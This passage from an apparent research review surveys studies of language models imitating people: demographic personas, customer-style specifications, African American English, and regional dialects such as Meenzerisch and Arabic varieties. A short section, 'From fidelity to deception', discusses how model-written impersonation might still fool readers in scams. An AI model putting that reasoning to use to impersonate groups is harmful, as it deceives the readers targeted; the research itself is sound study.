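The students seem to have found imitation easier than the police trainees did, and easier than some earlier research had suggested. De Boer and colleagues think that seeing another person's choices makes writers more aware of their own. But the tasks were also very different. The students wrote 30 to 40 words on average, could copy an opening and did not have to answer a reply, whereas the trainees had to keep up the imitation for an hour or more while an instructor challenged them. De Boer and colleagues also point out that the young women in their study resembled Lieke in age and background, so on Grant and MacLeod's theory they already had many of the resources they needed. A suspect in a murder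 case might have much less in common with the victim, but a suspect who had exchanged messages with the victim for years would know the style far better than a student with fifteen minutes to prepare.

De Boer and colleagues leave open whether the imitations would have fooled Lieke's mother or a forensic linguist. They advise analysts to consider imitation in any authorship case, especially when more than one possible author had access to the same phone or account.

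## Models answering as a member of a demographic group

A model told to answer as an elderly woman or a Black man usually gets only that label and has to supply the rest from its training. Much of the research on this comes from people who wanted to know whether models could replace human survey respondents. In *Large Language Models Cannot Replace Human Participants*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) argued that they could not, because models portray groups as outsiders imagine them and understate the differences within each group. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2025 under a milder title, *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*.

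### Portraits by outsiders

Wang and colleagues recruited 3,200 people to study 16 American identities based on race, gender, race and gender combined, age or disability. Some participants belonged to the group they answered for, and others imagined belonging to it. Four models from 2023, including GPT-4, answered the same questions 100 times each. One question asked what it is like to belong to the group in America today. Others covered political topics on which the groups differ, or asked whether a message was toxic.

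This method resembles the Imitation Game, with software in place of the judges. The software removed words that named the identity, then measured whether the model's answers were closer to those of real group members or to outsiders' imitations of them. The six measures included shared words, similarity of meaning and position on a five-point scale. The models' answers were often closer to the outsiders' imitations, though the evidence was weakest for tasks such as judging toxicity.

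Wang and colleagues attribute this to the training text. Online writing often carries its author's name but seldom states the author's race or disability, so the label "Black woman" may lead a model to text about Black women instead of text by them. Consistent with this explanation, when the researchers replaced the label with a name typical of the group, the models' answers as Black men and women mostly moved closer to those of real Black men and women, though they still differed. Names made less difference for white men and women.

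Human outsiders make similar mistakes. *Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023) describes an earlier experiment in which people wrote about themselves either as they were or as they imagined being Black or white. The imagined Black self-portraits contained the most stereotypes. In *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026), women made much larger errors than men when predicting men's judgements, while a model's errors were about the same whether it predicted men's or women's. A model is an outsider to every group, but its errors may vary less between groups than a person's.

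### Flattening within groups and exaggeration between them

On nearly every measure, the 100 answers a model gave for an identity varied less than the answers of real members. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 tended to use only three points of a five-point scale. When answering as non-binary people, the models often wrote that others ignored their pronouns. Real non-binary participants gave less uniform answers, and one used both "he" and "they". Raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, did not solve the problem, because GPT-4 began producing gibberish before its answers became as varied in meaning as people's.

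Those models are long out of date, but *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) found the same problem in newer ones. Further training on survey answers made it worse, and the best model trained this way kept only half the spread of human responses. The loss was also uneven, with simulated Nigerians keeping 11% of the human spread and simulated people from rich Western countries keeping 70–87%. Giving a model more information about an individual may not help much either. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) cites a large study of "digital twins", models that answer as particular people, in which the twins varied less than the humans on 154 of 164 outcomes.

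*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) seems to contradict this, since it reports that models stereotype groups and do not flatten them. Among real Americans, political views explain about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles. Among simulated ones, they explain 60–69%. But the two findings are compatible. If *B* is the variation between groups and *W* the variation within them, the share that group membership explains is

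*B* / (*B* + *W*)

If variation between groups (*B*) is 1 and variation within groups (*W*) is 9, group membership accounts for 10% of the total. If a model keeps *B* the same but shrinks *W* to 0.5, that share rises to 67%. A model can therefore make group membership look far more important than it is just by understating how much people within each group differ.

*How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) found that groups with very different human responses often got nearly the same response from a model. One of its tasks was predicting how much people would like the look of a website. This finding is harder to reconcile with evidence that models exaggerate group differences. Models may exaggerate differences in politics, where there are many stereotypes to draw on, and miss them in matters of taste, where there are few. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

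### How the prompt signals the group

The wording of a persona prompt changes how a model portrays a demographic group. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, tested nine kinds of prompt on five open models, across 15 combinations of race and gender. They assigned the role by direct instruction, by describing someone in the third person, or through an interview that the model continued. They signalled the group with an ordinary label, with survey-style categories, or with a title and surname.

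One of their measures counts "marked words", those that appear significantly more often in texts about one group than in texts about a reference group, usually white people or men. A common version of the test is

*z* = (log-odds of the word in the group's texts − log-odds in the reference texts) / standard error

and treats a word as distinctive when *z* is above 1.96. Among the commonest marked words were "resilience" and "ancestors" for Black women, "faith" and "hospitality" for Middle Eastern men, and "beer", "computer" and "stubble" for white men.

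Non-binary personas fared worst, with the most marked words and the least varied self-descriptions. Middle Eastern and Hispanic personas also did badly, and male personas did best. When playing Hispanic people, the models answered English prompts in another language in up to 10.5% of self-descriptions and social media bios, compared with at most 0.8% for any other racial group. Surnames and the interview format reduced both problems. But names also caused errors. The surname Jeanbaptiste, which Lutz and colleagues had chosen to suggest a Black American, led to a description of a history enthusiast from Paris.

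Format had a smaller effect on survey answers. The researchers measured how far each model's distribution of answers was from the real group's. A score of 0 is a perfect match, and random answers scored 0.25. The best model, the small OLMo-2-7B, averaged 0.14 with direct instructions and between 0.12 and 0.14 with interviews. Two of the largest models, Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B, did worse than random answers.

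Llama was good at finding the majority opinion in a group, but it scored poorly because it was overconfident. In 88% of cases it gave a single answer a probability above 99.9%. Suppose a group splits 60–40 on a yes-or-no question. A model that always gives the majority answer is off by 40 percentage points, while one that picks answers at random is off by only 10. This overconfidence is a serious defect in a simulated survey, but we can infer little from the score about whether any single answer would sound wrong.

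Lutz and colleagues treated differences between groups' self-descriptions as a sign of stereotyping and did not compare them with what real people write. *A Tale of Two Identities* (Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison by asking 126 Americans six questions about their lives, such as what an average day was like, and having three models answer as people with matching profiles. The models' Hispanic personas stood out for words such as "abuela", "salsa" and "arroz", while the real Hispanic participants stood out for words such as "technical", "science" and "god". Across all groups, the real participants mostly wrote about work, family and what they liked.

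When the prompt gave only race, the models' white personas scored 1.68 for diversity and their Asian personas 1.11. Real white and Asian participants scored 1.92 and 1.86, so most of the gap came from the models. Adding age, sex, occupation, nationality and relationship status raised the models' overall score only from 1.62 to 1.71, well below the human score of 1.91. The comparison is slightly unfair to the models, because their instructions mentioned race and the participants' questions did not. People told to answer "as a Hispanic woman" might also focus on that identity.

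### New wording, same point of view

A persona can change a model's vocabulary without changing the perspective from which it describes people. Sommerauer, Rambelli and Caselli (2025), in *Simulating Identity, Propagating Bias*, tested this with a pattern from social psychology. People tend to use abstract terms for behaviour they expect from a group ("he is punctual") and more concrete terms for behaviour that surprises them ("he arrived at nine"). They are also expected to stereotype their own group less, and so to describe its members more concretely.

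The researchers took stereotypes that Reddit users had reported about themselves and asked six open models to write about, for example, a German who is always on time, one who is not, and one who hates mice. The models wrote as a plain assistant or as one of 11 personas, such as a socialist, a conservative or a baby boomer. The researchers then used dictionaries to score the words for concreteness on a scale from 1 to 5.

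Personas hardly changed the scores. The largest Qwen model averaged 2.99 when describing the stereotypical case as an assistant, 2.95 with political personas and 2.98 with generational ones. A model playing a millennial also described millennials no differently from one playing a member of another generation. The personas did change the wording, which differed more between political and generational personas than among personas of the same type.

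Sommerauer and colleagues conclude that the texts remain stereotyped whoever the supposed author is. The evidence for this is mixed, because the models wrote just as abstractly about a German who hates mice, which is not a stereotype. They may write abstractly about everyone. The study also had no real millennials or socialists perform the same task, so we don't know how much their language would have shifted. Still, a persona that speaks the same way about "us" and "them" lacks a difference that the theory predicts in a real member's language.

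### Personas built from style

These studies name a type of person and leave the model to work out how that person writes, whereas Konnelly and colleagues started from the writing. They draw on a sociolinguistic view that a persona is a social type people build through repeated language choices, rather than a set of traits that explain how they write. Their eight personas are types of customer, such as an anxious inquirer and a frustrated complainer, not demographic groups.

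Each simulated customer had two specifications. One listed traits, motives and sample phrases. The other set a level, from none to high, for eight features, including questions, hedges, fillers, capitals and internet abbreviations. It also included rules to suppress the model's usual helpful manner. Nine text models and one voice model then played the customers in 4,103 conversations with five customer-service systems.

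The researchers measured how distinct the personas were by splitting each customer's side of the conversation into sequences of two to four characters and comparing every pair of conversations. They used these comparisons to calculate an AUC for each model and each kind of specification.

| Model | AUC with traits | AUC with feature levels |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
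| GPT-5-mini | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o (voice) | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, high reasoning | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, low reasoning | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.42 | 0.41 |

Several scores are worse than guessing, probably because of the study's design. Each persona did each task once, so two conversations by the same persona were always about different tasks, while a fifth of the pairs from different personas shared a task. If sharing a task always made conversations more alike and style had no effect, the AUC would be 0.4. The Gemini and Gemma scores are therefore close to what a model with no persona style would get, and the other models did somewhat better than their scores suggest.

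Stronger models were not reliably better. Haiku, the smallest Claude model, almost matched Opus and gained more from the feature levels. More reasoning raised Gemini Flash's scores, but not above 0.5. Konnelly and colleagues found that a model's family predicted the effect better than its capability did, and they suspect the cause is how each developer trains its models to be helpful. To play a rude or rambling customer, a model must drop its assistant manner, and more capable models do not necessarily do this more readily. When the researchers removed the rules against that manner, GPT-5-mini's AUC fell from 0.65 to 0.52. This looks similar to the leakage that Grant and MacLeod saw in human impostors.

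A separate score measured whether the customers differed in the intended direction, for instance whether those meant to hedge most actually did. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. Opus's score rose from 0.24 with traits to 0.63 with feature levels, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's stayed at 0.02. GPT-5-mini improved most on abbreviations such as "lol", which assistants normally avoid.

Scores for two customers, the busy multitasker and the tech-savvy expert, remained at or below chance with every model. Their specifications mostly list things they don't do. The measure relies on recurring character sequences, and a customer who uses no fillers, hedges or abbreviations produces few distinctive ones, so the scores depend mainly on the vocabulary of the task. When Opus played the multitasker, the conversations were less similar to one another (0.19) than to other customers' (0.24).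 The low scores may reflect the limits of the measure as much as a failure by the models.

The study was a pilot, and longer conversations showed clearer differences, so the scores may not apply to short posts. Some models followed their instructions mechanically, repeating "Thank you so much!" to be polite or putting "um" at the start of sentences. Two annotators compared small samples of the two versions, but they did not judge whether a person had written them.

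### From fidelity to deception

A model that fails the tests above may still be useful to someone planning to deceive. They only need a particular reader to accept a particular message, which a model may achieve without representing the group faithfully.

Stereotypes can persuade strangers, as they did in Herring and Martinson's game. A supposed Hispanic commenter who keeps mentioning an abuela may therefore annoy Hispanic readers but seem authentic to everyone else. A model that writes like an outsider is still as convincing as an untrained human impostor, whom even insiders may not notice. In Cardiff, gay judges often failed to spot straight men pretending to be gay.

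Flattening could even make an impersonation more convincing in a single exchange. If 60% of a group holds some opinion, a model that always expresses it will never surprise an insider who expects the majority view, whereas real members will do so 40% of the time. But twenty independent members would all give the majority answer only about once in 27,000 times, so anyone who sees twenty invented members all agree should be suspicious. A plain style has a similar advantage. The tech-savvy expert was a poor test customer because nothing made him recognisable, but an impostor may benefit from having no habits for a reader to question.

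In *The Impostor is Among Us*, Lazik, Katins and colleagues (2025) found that participants could tell AI-written personas from those written by experts in human-computer interaction. Participants found the AI personas more stereotypical and their language somewhat robotic, but also found them clearer and more informative. However, these personas were profiles of imaginary users for product designers rather than messages from someone claiming to be real.

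None of these experiments had members and non-members of a group judge whether the same model-written messages were genuine. They also mostly used a model's first answer, while an impostor can discard a caricature and keep a better draft. Opinion surveys also can't show whether a model can write in a group's dialect. Many of the tests use direct questions about identity, such as "What is it like to be a Black woman in America?" These invite answers about heritage and resilience, but a scam message about an unpaid invoice may need only a name and a plausible tone.

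## Models writing African American English

Several research teams have tested how well models write African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans and some other people speak. Like any dialect, it has rules. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026) gives the example "he be walking to school", in which the habitual "be" marks something that happens regularly. A speaker would not use it for a single walk happening now. Speakers can also leave out "is" or "are", as in "she fun", and can use several negative words for a single negative, as in "I ain't doing nothing wrong".

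*Finding A Voice* (Finch, Paek et al., 2025) cites an estimate that 80% of Black Americans use African American English, and the dialect varies with speakers' region, generation and situation. The presence or absence of its features in a message therefore doesn't establish whether the writer is Black.

### Ratings by Black Americans

Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025), in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, asked 228 Black Americans who knew African American English to rate text by people and by models. Each rater read the beginning of a real interview answer or tweet, followed by a highlighted continuation. The continuation came from either the original speaker or a model (GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 or Mixtral) that had seen a few real examples of the dialect. Raters did not know which. They marked how far they agreed with six statements, and the researchers converted their answers to a scale from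 −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree).

The interviews came from the Corpus of Regional African American Language, a public collection of transcribed conversations with speakers of the dialect. These are the average ratings for the interview continuations:

| Statement about the continuation | People | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3 | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is coherent | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
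| It contains features of the dialect | 0.18 | 1.18 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| A Black American would say it | 0.39 | 1.01 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| It sounds like mockery | −0.88 | −0.57 | −0.46 | −0.74 |

All three models scored higher than real speakers for coherence, though the differences could be due to chance. Transcripts of speech contain false starts and notes such as "[laughter]", which probably made the human answers look less coherent than they sounded. On average, raters did not think that the models were mocking anyone, except in Llama's tweets, which averaged 0.14 for mockery, compared with −0.79 for real tweets. The averages also include bad cases, such as a Mixtral answer that respelled "my" as "mah" and "that" as "dat" throughout, which a rater strongly agreed sounded like mockery.

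Raters were more confident that the models' answers contained dialect than that real speakers' answers did. The gap was even wider for tweets. Raters tended to disagree that the real tweets sounded like something a Black American would say (−0.30), but agreed that GPT-4o-mini's did (0.79). As in the Imitation Game, real members of a group can seem less typical than an imitation of them. Sandoval and colleagues acknowledge that if the human text has the right amount of dialect, a model that scores higher may be using too much.

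### Counting features

Feature density is how often a dialect feature appears in a fixed amount of text, such as 100 words or 10,000 sentences. Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, used it to compare models with people. (African-American Vernacular English is another name for African American English.) They had three models write 1,000 life stories each, in the style of the interviews in the same public collection, as well as many thousands of tweets. Then they wrote software to find seven grammatical features in the models' text and in real interviews and tweets.

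The table gives the number of sentences per 10,000 that contained each of four of these features. "Done" here marks a completed action, as in "I done lost my wallet".

| Feature | People | Gemma 2 | Llama 3 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ain't", interviews | 85 | 254 | 159 | 1 |
| "Ain't", tweets | 242 | 202 | 881 | 116 |
| Habitual "be", interviews | 30 | 5 | 14 | 11 |
| Habitual "be", tweets | 44 | 36 | 4 | 88 |
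| Multiple negation, interviews | 515 | 188 | 231 | 23 |
| Multiple negation, tweets | 250 | 72 | 267 | 205 |
| "Done", interviews | 11 | 4 | 2 | 0.1 |
| "Done", tweets | 14 | 13 | 66 | 3 |

The models used most of these features less often than people did. Llama used "ain't" in tweets more than three times as often as people did, and habitual "be" about a tenth as often. GPT-4o-mini almost never used "ain't" in interviews, but used habitual "be" in tweets twice as often as people did. A model can therefore use roughly the right amount of dialect overall while using individual features too often or too rarely.

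The exact figures are less reliable than they look. The software for detecting habitual "be" was right about 99% of the time in a small hand-checked sample, but only 0.3% of the human interview sentences contained the feature, so a program that never found it would have been right 99.7% of the time. Dunlap and McCoy also report densities per 100 words, but only for samples of the human interviews. For habitual "be" these are around 0.5, far higher than the per-sentence figures imply. Large gaps, such as the absence of "ain't" from GPT-4o-mini's output, are probably real, but small ones may not be.

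Dunlap and McCoy also looked at which grammatical subjects appeared with each feature. People in the interviews were most likely to use habitual "be" after "everybody", which no model did. Gemma used "ain't" after "it" about eight times as often as people did. Dunlap and McCoy call this misuse, but a sentence with a less common subject can still be grammatical. Some of the difference may also be because the models told different kinds of stories.

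The life stories in the interviews were often stereotyped. When Dunlap and McCoy read ten interviews from each model, they found stories of absent fathers, gangs, poverty, and escape through basketball or the military. Some also expressed pride in Black history or described mentoring young people. The tweets contained few stereotypes, perhaps because their prompts did not ask for a life story.

The models' writing was also more cheerful than the human text, though only GPT-4o-mini's was much more so. On a scale from −1 (most negative) to +1 (most positive), sentences by people averaged 0.14, those by Gemma 0.15, those by Llama 0.16 and those by GPT-4o-mini 0.26. The researchers did not test how cheerful the models' writing is in standard English, so GPT-4o-mini's writing may be this cheerful in general.

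### Silent correction

In both of these studies, researchers asked the models for the dialect. A model asked only to continue a conversation may drop the dialect without being told to, which is known as silent correction. De Timmerman and colleagues tested for this with 100 excerpts from interviews in the same collection. Each model saw five turns of conversation and a one-line summary of the next turn, then wrote that turn. The instructions did not mention dialect.

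Between 5.0% and 7.5% of the models' turns contained at least one of five dialect features, compared with 14% of real speakers' turns at the same points. The human figure comes from only 100 turns, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 22%. The summaries were written in standard English, which may also have made the models more likely to use it.

A model that rarely uses the dialect may still recognise it. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the best of the tested models at spotting the five features when it reasoned before answering, but it used them least. Use of the dialect also depended heavily on the excerpt. Most excerpts produced little or none in 50 attempts, while for a few the model used it almost every time.

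*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports a larger audit of six open models. The researchers took 17,479 real tweets and had another model translate them into standard English. They then split each tweet in two and compared how probable a model found each version of the second half:

*b* = log P(dialect ending | dialect opening) − log P(standard ending | dialect opening)

When *b* is negative, the model gives the standard ending a higher probability even though the writer began in dialect. For example, after "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six models gave "I'm going to stay in my room" a higher probability than "Imma stay in my room". On average across the tweets, all six models gave standard endings a higher probability. Multiple negation was associated with the strongest preference for standard English.

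This measure probably exaggerates how often a model would switch to standard English, because dialect has more possible spellings. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance to continuing in dialect, split equally among four spellings, and a 40% chance to one standard version. It would write in dialect more often than not, but each dialect spelling would have only a 15% chance and rank below the standard version.

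Asking the models to choose between two endings avoids some of this problem, but the results were less consistent. After a dialect opening, Phi-4 chose the standard ending 60% of the time, while Gemma 3 chose the dialect ending 63% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 was close to 50–50. These percentages are also fragile, because they depend on where the researchers cut the tweet. When the cut was at the midpoint, Phi-4 chose the dialect ending 60% of the time. The researchers attribute this to awkward joins that made the standard ending ungrammatical.

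### Steering a model back to the dialect

The same researchers then tried to reduce the bias by steering, which changes a model's internal calculations as it writes, without retraining it. They measured how these calculations differed between the dialect and standard versions of the same tweets, then shifted each model towards the dialect. With steering, the models chose the dialect ending 18 to 24 percentage points more often after a dialect opening. After a standard opening, their choices changed by no more than three points. Instructions and examples in the prompt had smaller effects than steering.

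Three native speakers compared steered and unsteered continuations of 200 dialect openings without knowing which was which. They judged the steered version closer to the writer's dialect in 73% of cases and the unsteered version closer in 10%, with the rest tied. They found the steered version more natural in 63% of cases and the unsteered version more natural in 11%. All three judges were on the research team, so independent speakers should repeat the comparison.

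The judges also flagged 35% of the unsteered continuations as exaggerated, compared with 5% of the steered ones. Unsteered models may sometimes drop the dialect for standard English and at other times overdo it. The result also means that a model's ordinary output is a poor guide to its limits, since anyone with access to an open model's internals can change how it writes.

### Too many correct features

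Sandoval and colleagues' raters found GPT-4o-mini's interview answers richer in dialect than real speakers' answers, yet Dunlap and McCoy found that the same model almost never used "ain't" and seldom used multiple negation. Both results can be right, because Sandoval and colleagues gave the model real examples and the start of a real answer and asked for a short continuation, while Dunlap and McCoy gave it only a description of the speaker and asked for thousands of words. The raters could also count vocabulary, spelling and phrases such as "you feel me" as features of the dialect, whereas Dunlap and McCoy used software that detected only grammatical features.

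The studies also measured different things. Coherence ratings measure whether a single answer makes sense, which it can do in any dialect. Feature counts measure how often a model uses a dialect feature across many texts, whether or not readers like them. In spontaneous continuation, nobody asks the model for dialect, so the results show what it does by default more than what it can do.

An invented message shows how a text can be correct sentence by sentence and still be wrong overall:

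> My sister be working late, so I be getting the kids. The school right by my job. Can't nobody else get there on time. She done told the teacher, and I ain't had no problems.

Every feature in the message follows the dialect's rules. Habitual "be" describes things that happen regularly (the sister working late and the writer collecting the children), and the dialect allows the missing "is" and the multiple negatives where they appear. But the message has six features in 35 words (two uses of habitual "be", one missing "is", two multiple negations and one "done"), or about 17 per 100 words. If the writer had kept only "my sister be working late" and put the rest in standard English at the same length, the density would be about 3 per 100 words.

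Dialect features are usually much less dense in real conversation. In De Timmerman and colleagues' sample of 100 five-turn excerpts, 37 had none of the five features counted, and only 22 had more than one of them. The invented message has three of the five in four short sentences. A real speaker might write one such message, but someone who always writes this way is probably imitating the dialect. Police trainees made the same mistake when they dropped the g from nearly every "-ing" word.

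A rater would probably strongly agree that the message contains dialect, and a grammar check would find nothing wrong. Evaluators could also miss the problem if they measured only average density. One message like this and five of the same length in standard English average about 3 features per 100 words, the same as six messages with one feature each. Evaluators therefore need to measure how density varies between messages as well as its average.

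Density also affects how people react. Finch and colleagues had 12 students who regularly used the dialect rate chatbot conversations with low, medium or high levels of it. Ratings generally fell as the level rose, and a chatbot writing standard English did best on every measure. The high-dialect versions also respelled many more words to suggest pronunciation, and the researchers think this caused much of the drop. The researchers instructed the models to write as a middle-aged African American woman, but several students said most of the models sounded like a young man.

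### What speakers want from chatbots

Sandoval and colleagues also asked 104 Black Americans when they would want a chatbot or writing tool to use the dialect. Most wanted either standard English or a setting that let them choose. They leaned towards standard English for email but were more willing to let a tool match their dialect automatically in text messages.

In *Not Like Us, Hunty*, Basoah, Chechelnitsky and colleagues (2025) asked 498 speakers of African American English hard questions about short videos. Participants received suggestions from two assistants, one using the dialect and the other using standard English. They trusted the standard English assistant slightly more and accepted its suggestions slightly more often. They also preferred it overall, by a wider margin. Some enjoyed the dialect version, and one said that its answers "felt more like me talking". Others called it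 unnatural or mocking, even though at least four out of five other participants had already judged each of its phrases to be in the dialect.

Correcting the dialect can also offend. In *Should AI Mimic People?*, Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 Black Americans about writing tools such as autocorrect and ChatGPT. The interviewees found it hurtful when tools failed to recognise common names and expressions, but were also uncomfortable when tools imitated the dialect, because they wondered what assumptions lay behind it. Voice may matter too. In a separate test with eight students, Finch and colleagues found that an African American voice speaking standard English did better than a standard voice.

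These preferences are relevant to whether developers should limit models' use of the dialect, but they are weak evidence about whether the writing could deceive readers. Participants in these studies knew they were judging software, and some objected to a machine using the dialect at all. Someone who believed a Black person had written the same words would have no reason to object on those grounds.

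## Regional dialects in text and in synthetic voices

African American English has millions of speakers, a public collection of recorded interviews and a large research literature. Most regional dialects have far fewer speakers, recordings and studies. People use them in casual speech and seldom write them down, so language models have had little chance to learn them. In speech, an impostor can also use software that changes a real speaker's voice, and then the model's knowledge of the dialect may not matter.

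### Words of the Mainz dialect

Meenzerisch is the dialect of the German city of Mainz and the traditional language of its carnival speeches, which national television broadcasts every year. For *Meenz bleibt Meenz, but Large Language Models Do Not Speak Its Dialect*, Bui, Mager and colleagues (2026) digitised a 1966 dictionary with 2,351 usable entries, such as "Schimmes" (hunger), "Rachebutzer" (sour wine) and "Aaweiderworschd" (pickled cucumber). They gave 12 open models the Standard German meanings of 1,851 of these words and asked for the dialect words.

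The best model, GPT-OSS 120B, got 1.51% right, or about 28 words. The models averaged 0.56%, or about ten words, compared with 58.77% on the same task in English. In the other direction, when they had to explain a dialect word in Standard German, they averaged 4.24%, compared with 86.89% for English words.

An answer counted as correct only if it matched the dictionary's spelling exactly. Few people write Meenzerisch, so a model could produce a spelling that any local would recognise and still be marked wrong. Spelling cannot be the main problem, though, because it didn't matter when the models explained the words, and they failed at that too. A bigger gap is that the study didn't test native speakers. The dialect has been losing words for decades, so a young person from Mainz may do no better than a model on some of the 1966 entries.

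The test is also harder than impersonation in one way, because a dialect dictionary collects unusual words, while most words in a real message are ordinary ones in their local form. Bui and colleagues quote a speaker who says "Kuldur ist wischtisch" ("culture is important"). The Standard German is "Kultur ist wichtig", and the differences follow regular sound changes, such as "sch" for "ch". Someone could write that sentence without knowing rare dialect words like "Rachebutzer". But when the researchers gave one model a list of such rules, its score for producing words went from 1.03% to 0.76%, which is no real change. They did not test whole sentences.

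*Indirect Question Answering in English, German and Bavarian* (2026) describes a survey in which 76 Bavarian speakers rated ten short answers, nine written by GPT-4o-mini and one translated by a person. On a scale from 0 to 3 for how much dialect they contained, the model's answers averaged 1.1 and the human translation scored 2.5. The gap was much smaller when speakers rated whether they would say the sentence themselves, at 1.4 against 1.8. Bavarian varies from place to place, which may explain why even the human translation did not score higher on this second question. Speakers may also accept sentences with little dialect because they use colloquial German as well. The survey included only one human translation, and the model was old and small.

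### Understanding a dialect and writing it

A model can understand a dialect that it does not write. *DiaLLM* (Painter, Srirag and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer in northern England who complains about a late parcel and says that "summat were up wi' the courier". A modern model will understand this but reply in standard American English. *Alexandria* (2026), a translation test covering 13 Arabic dialects, similarly found that models translated better from the dialects into English than from English into the dialects.

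Painter and colleagues trained three small open models on text from 18 varieties of English, then adapted some versions specifically to Australian, Indian or Northern British English. Their main finding was a "robustness–generation gap", meaning that a model's scores for understanding dialect are a poor guide to how it writes. For example, four versions of one model adapted to Northern British English, which differed only in the final stage of training, all scored between 79 and 81 out of 100 at recognising the sentiment of British text. But when judges compared the writing of three versions that had gone through an extra stage, one received 52% of the votes for most dialectal, where an even split would be 33%.

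The judges were six native or near-native speakers, two for each variety, who did not know which version had written each text. They first compared text from a version trained on dialect examples with text from one trained on standard English. With ties excluded, they judged the dialect-trained version more dialectal in 84% of comparisons for Indian English and 87% for Northern British English, but only 48% for Australian English.

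The judges only chose which of two texts was more dialectal, so a text could win without sounding like a real person. One model adapted to Northern British English wrote about making "decisions that align with me core values". "Me" for "my" is a real feature of northern speech, but the rest of the phrase sounds like a company report. Each percentage also comes from at most 50 judgements, and the two Australian judges agreed barely more often than they would by chance.

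One of the training methods rewarded a model for using features listed in a linguistic atlas of English varieties. The model used more of these features, but the judges did not consistently find its output more dialectal than that of simpler training. The atlas records that a feature exists somewhere in a variety, but not whether it would sound natural in a given sentence. *DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case from an earlier system based on the same atlas. Its Irish English included "Thou have any tips", which Irish annotators marked as archaic.

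Painter and colleagues also used another model, Phi-4, to judge the same texts, but it was a poor substitute for insider judges. When comparing training aimed at one variety with broader dialect training, Phi-4 chose the targeted version every time for all three varieties. Human judges made the same choice in 71% of cases for Indian English and 85% for Northern British English, but in only 34% for Australian English.

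### Scarce text and the pull of the standard

Scarce written text is the obvious explanation for these results, and it probably accounts for most of the Mainz result. The models seem never to have learned the Mainz vocabulary, since they could neither produce the words nor explain them, and neither rules nor examples helped much.

People across the Arab world speak regional dialects but do most formal writing in Modern Standard Arabic, so the standard dominates the text that models learn from. *Can Dialects Be Steered Like Languages?* (Elozeiri, Abassy and colleagues, 2026) tested two models built for Arabic, ALLaM and Fanar, with prompts written in four dialects. Eight native raters, two for each dialect, scored 7,200 replies from all versions of the models without knowing which model had written them. One of their scales measured how close a reply was to Modern Standard Arabic, from 1 to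 5.

The researchers also told the models explicitly to use the dialect. Software gave those replies, which the raters did not see, a dialect score between 0 and 1. The score is the probability that the text is in any dialect multiplied by the probability that it is in the right one.

| Dialect of the prompt | ALLaM, formality | Fanar, formality | ALLaM, dialect score without and with instruction | Fanar, dialect score without and with instruction |
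|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian | 3.2 | 5.0 | 0.31, 0.63 | 0.02, 0.38 |
| Moroccan | 4.2 | 4.3 | 0.17, 0.52 | 0.03, 0.35 |
| Saudi | 4.4 | 4.7 | 0.04, 0.19 | 0.00, 0.03 |
| Syrian | 3.2 | 4.3 | 0.09, 0.26 | 0.01, 0.16 |

Fanar therefore replied to Egyptian Arabic in almost pure standard Arabic. A plain instruction raised its dialect score from 0.02 to 0.38, so the model must already have been able to write much more Egyptian Arabic than it did by default. Scarcity alone does not explain that gap. Training may have given the model some ability in the dialect while also teaching it to use standard Arabic in written replies.

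The low scores for Saudi and Syrian Arabic are partly a measurement problem, because neighbouring dialects overlap. If the software accepts any dialect from the right region, ALLaM's score for Syrian with the instruction rises from 0.26 to 0.61. *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (2026) reports the same problem with GPT-5. A model judge gave GPT-5's dialogue continuations about 0.96 out of 1 for each of five countries, whereas a dialect-identification program gave them 0.91 for Egypt, 0.51 for Saudi Arabia and 0.05 for Algeria. Some of the program's scores are low because it assigns a text to a neighbouring dialect, but the judge's uniform scores are hardly more believable.

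More dialect did not always improve the writing. When Elozeiri and colleagues steered Fanar towards Moroccan Arabic by altering its internal calculations, the raters found the replies more authentic but less fluent and less coherent. The raters' average score fell from 3.0 to 2.7, while a model judge's average for the same condition rose from 2.9 to 4.1.

Scarcity also doesn't explain the results for Canadian English well, since Canadians write a great deal online. Oh and colleagues tested 17 models on nine national varieties of English, asking them to identify the variety of a conversation or to pick the reply that matched it. The best models were right about 70% of the time overall, but no model reached 40% for Canadian English. Claude Opus 4.1 identified it correctly in 33% of conversations and labelled another 31% as American. Canadian writing mixes British and American conventions, so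 it is often hard to distinguish from either. Human readers would have the same difficulty, so the low scores are only weak evidence that a model would fail to pass as Canadian.

Oh and colleagues also noticed errors that look like overgeneralisation. Models changed "eggplant" to "aubergine" for Australians, who say "eggplant", and "organize" to "organise" for Canadians, who mostly keep the z. The models also reverted to standard American grammar even when instructed not to. Extra training raised a small model's score from about 30% to about 90% on short conversations, but those conversations came from the same process as the training material. On real text, the score rose less, from 39% to 58%.

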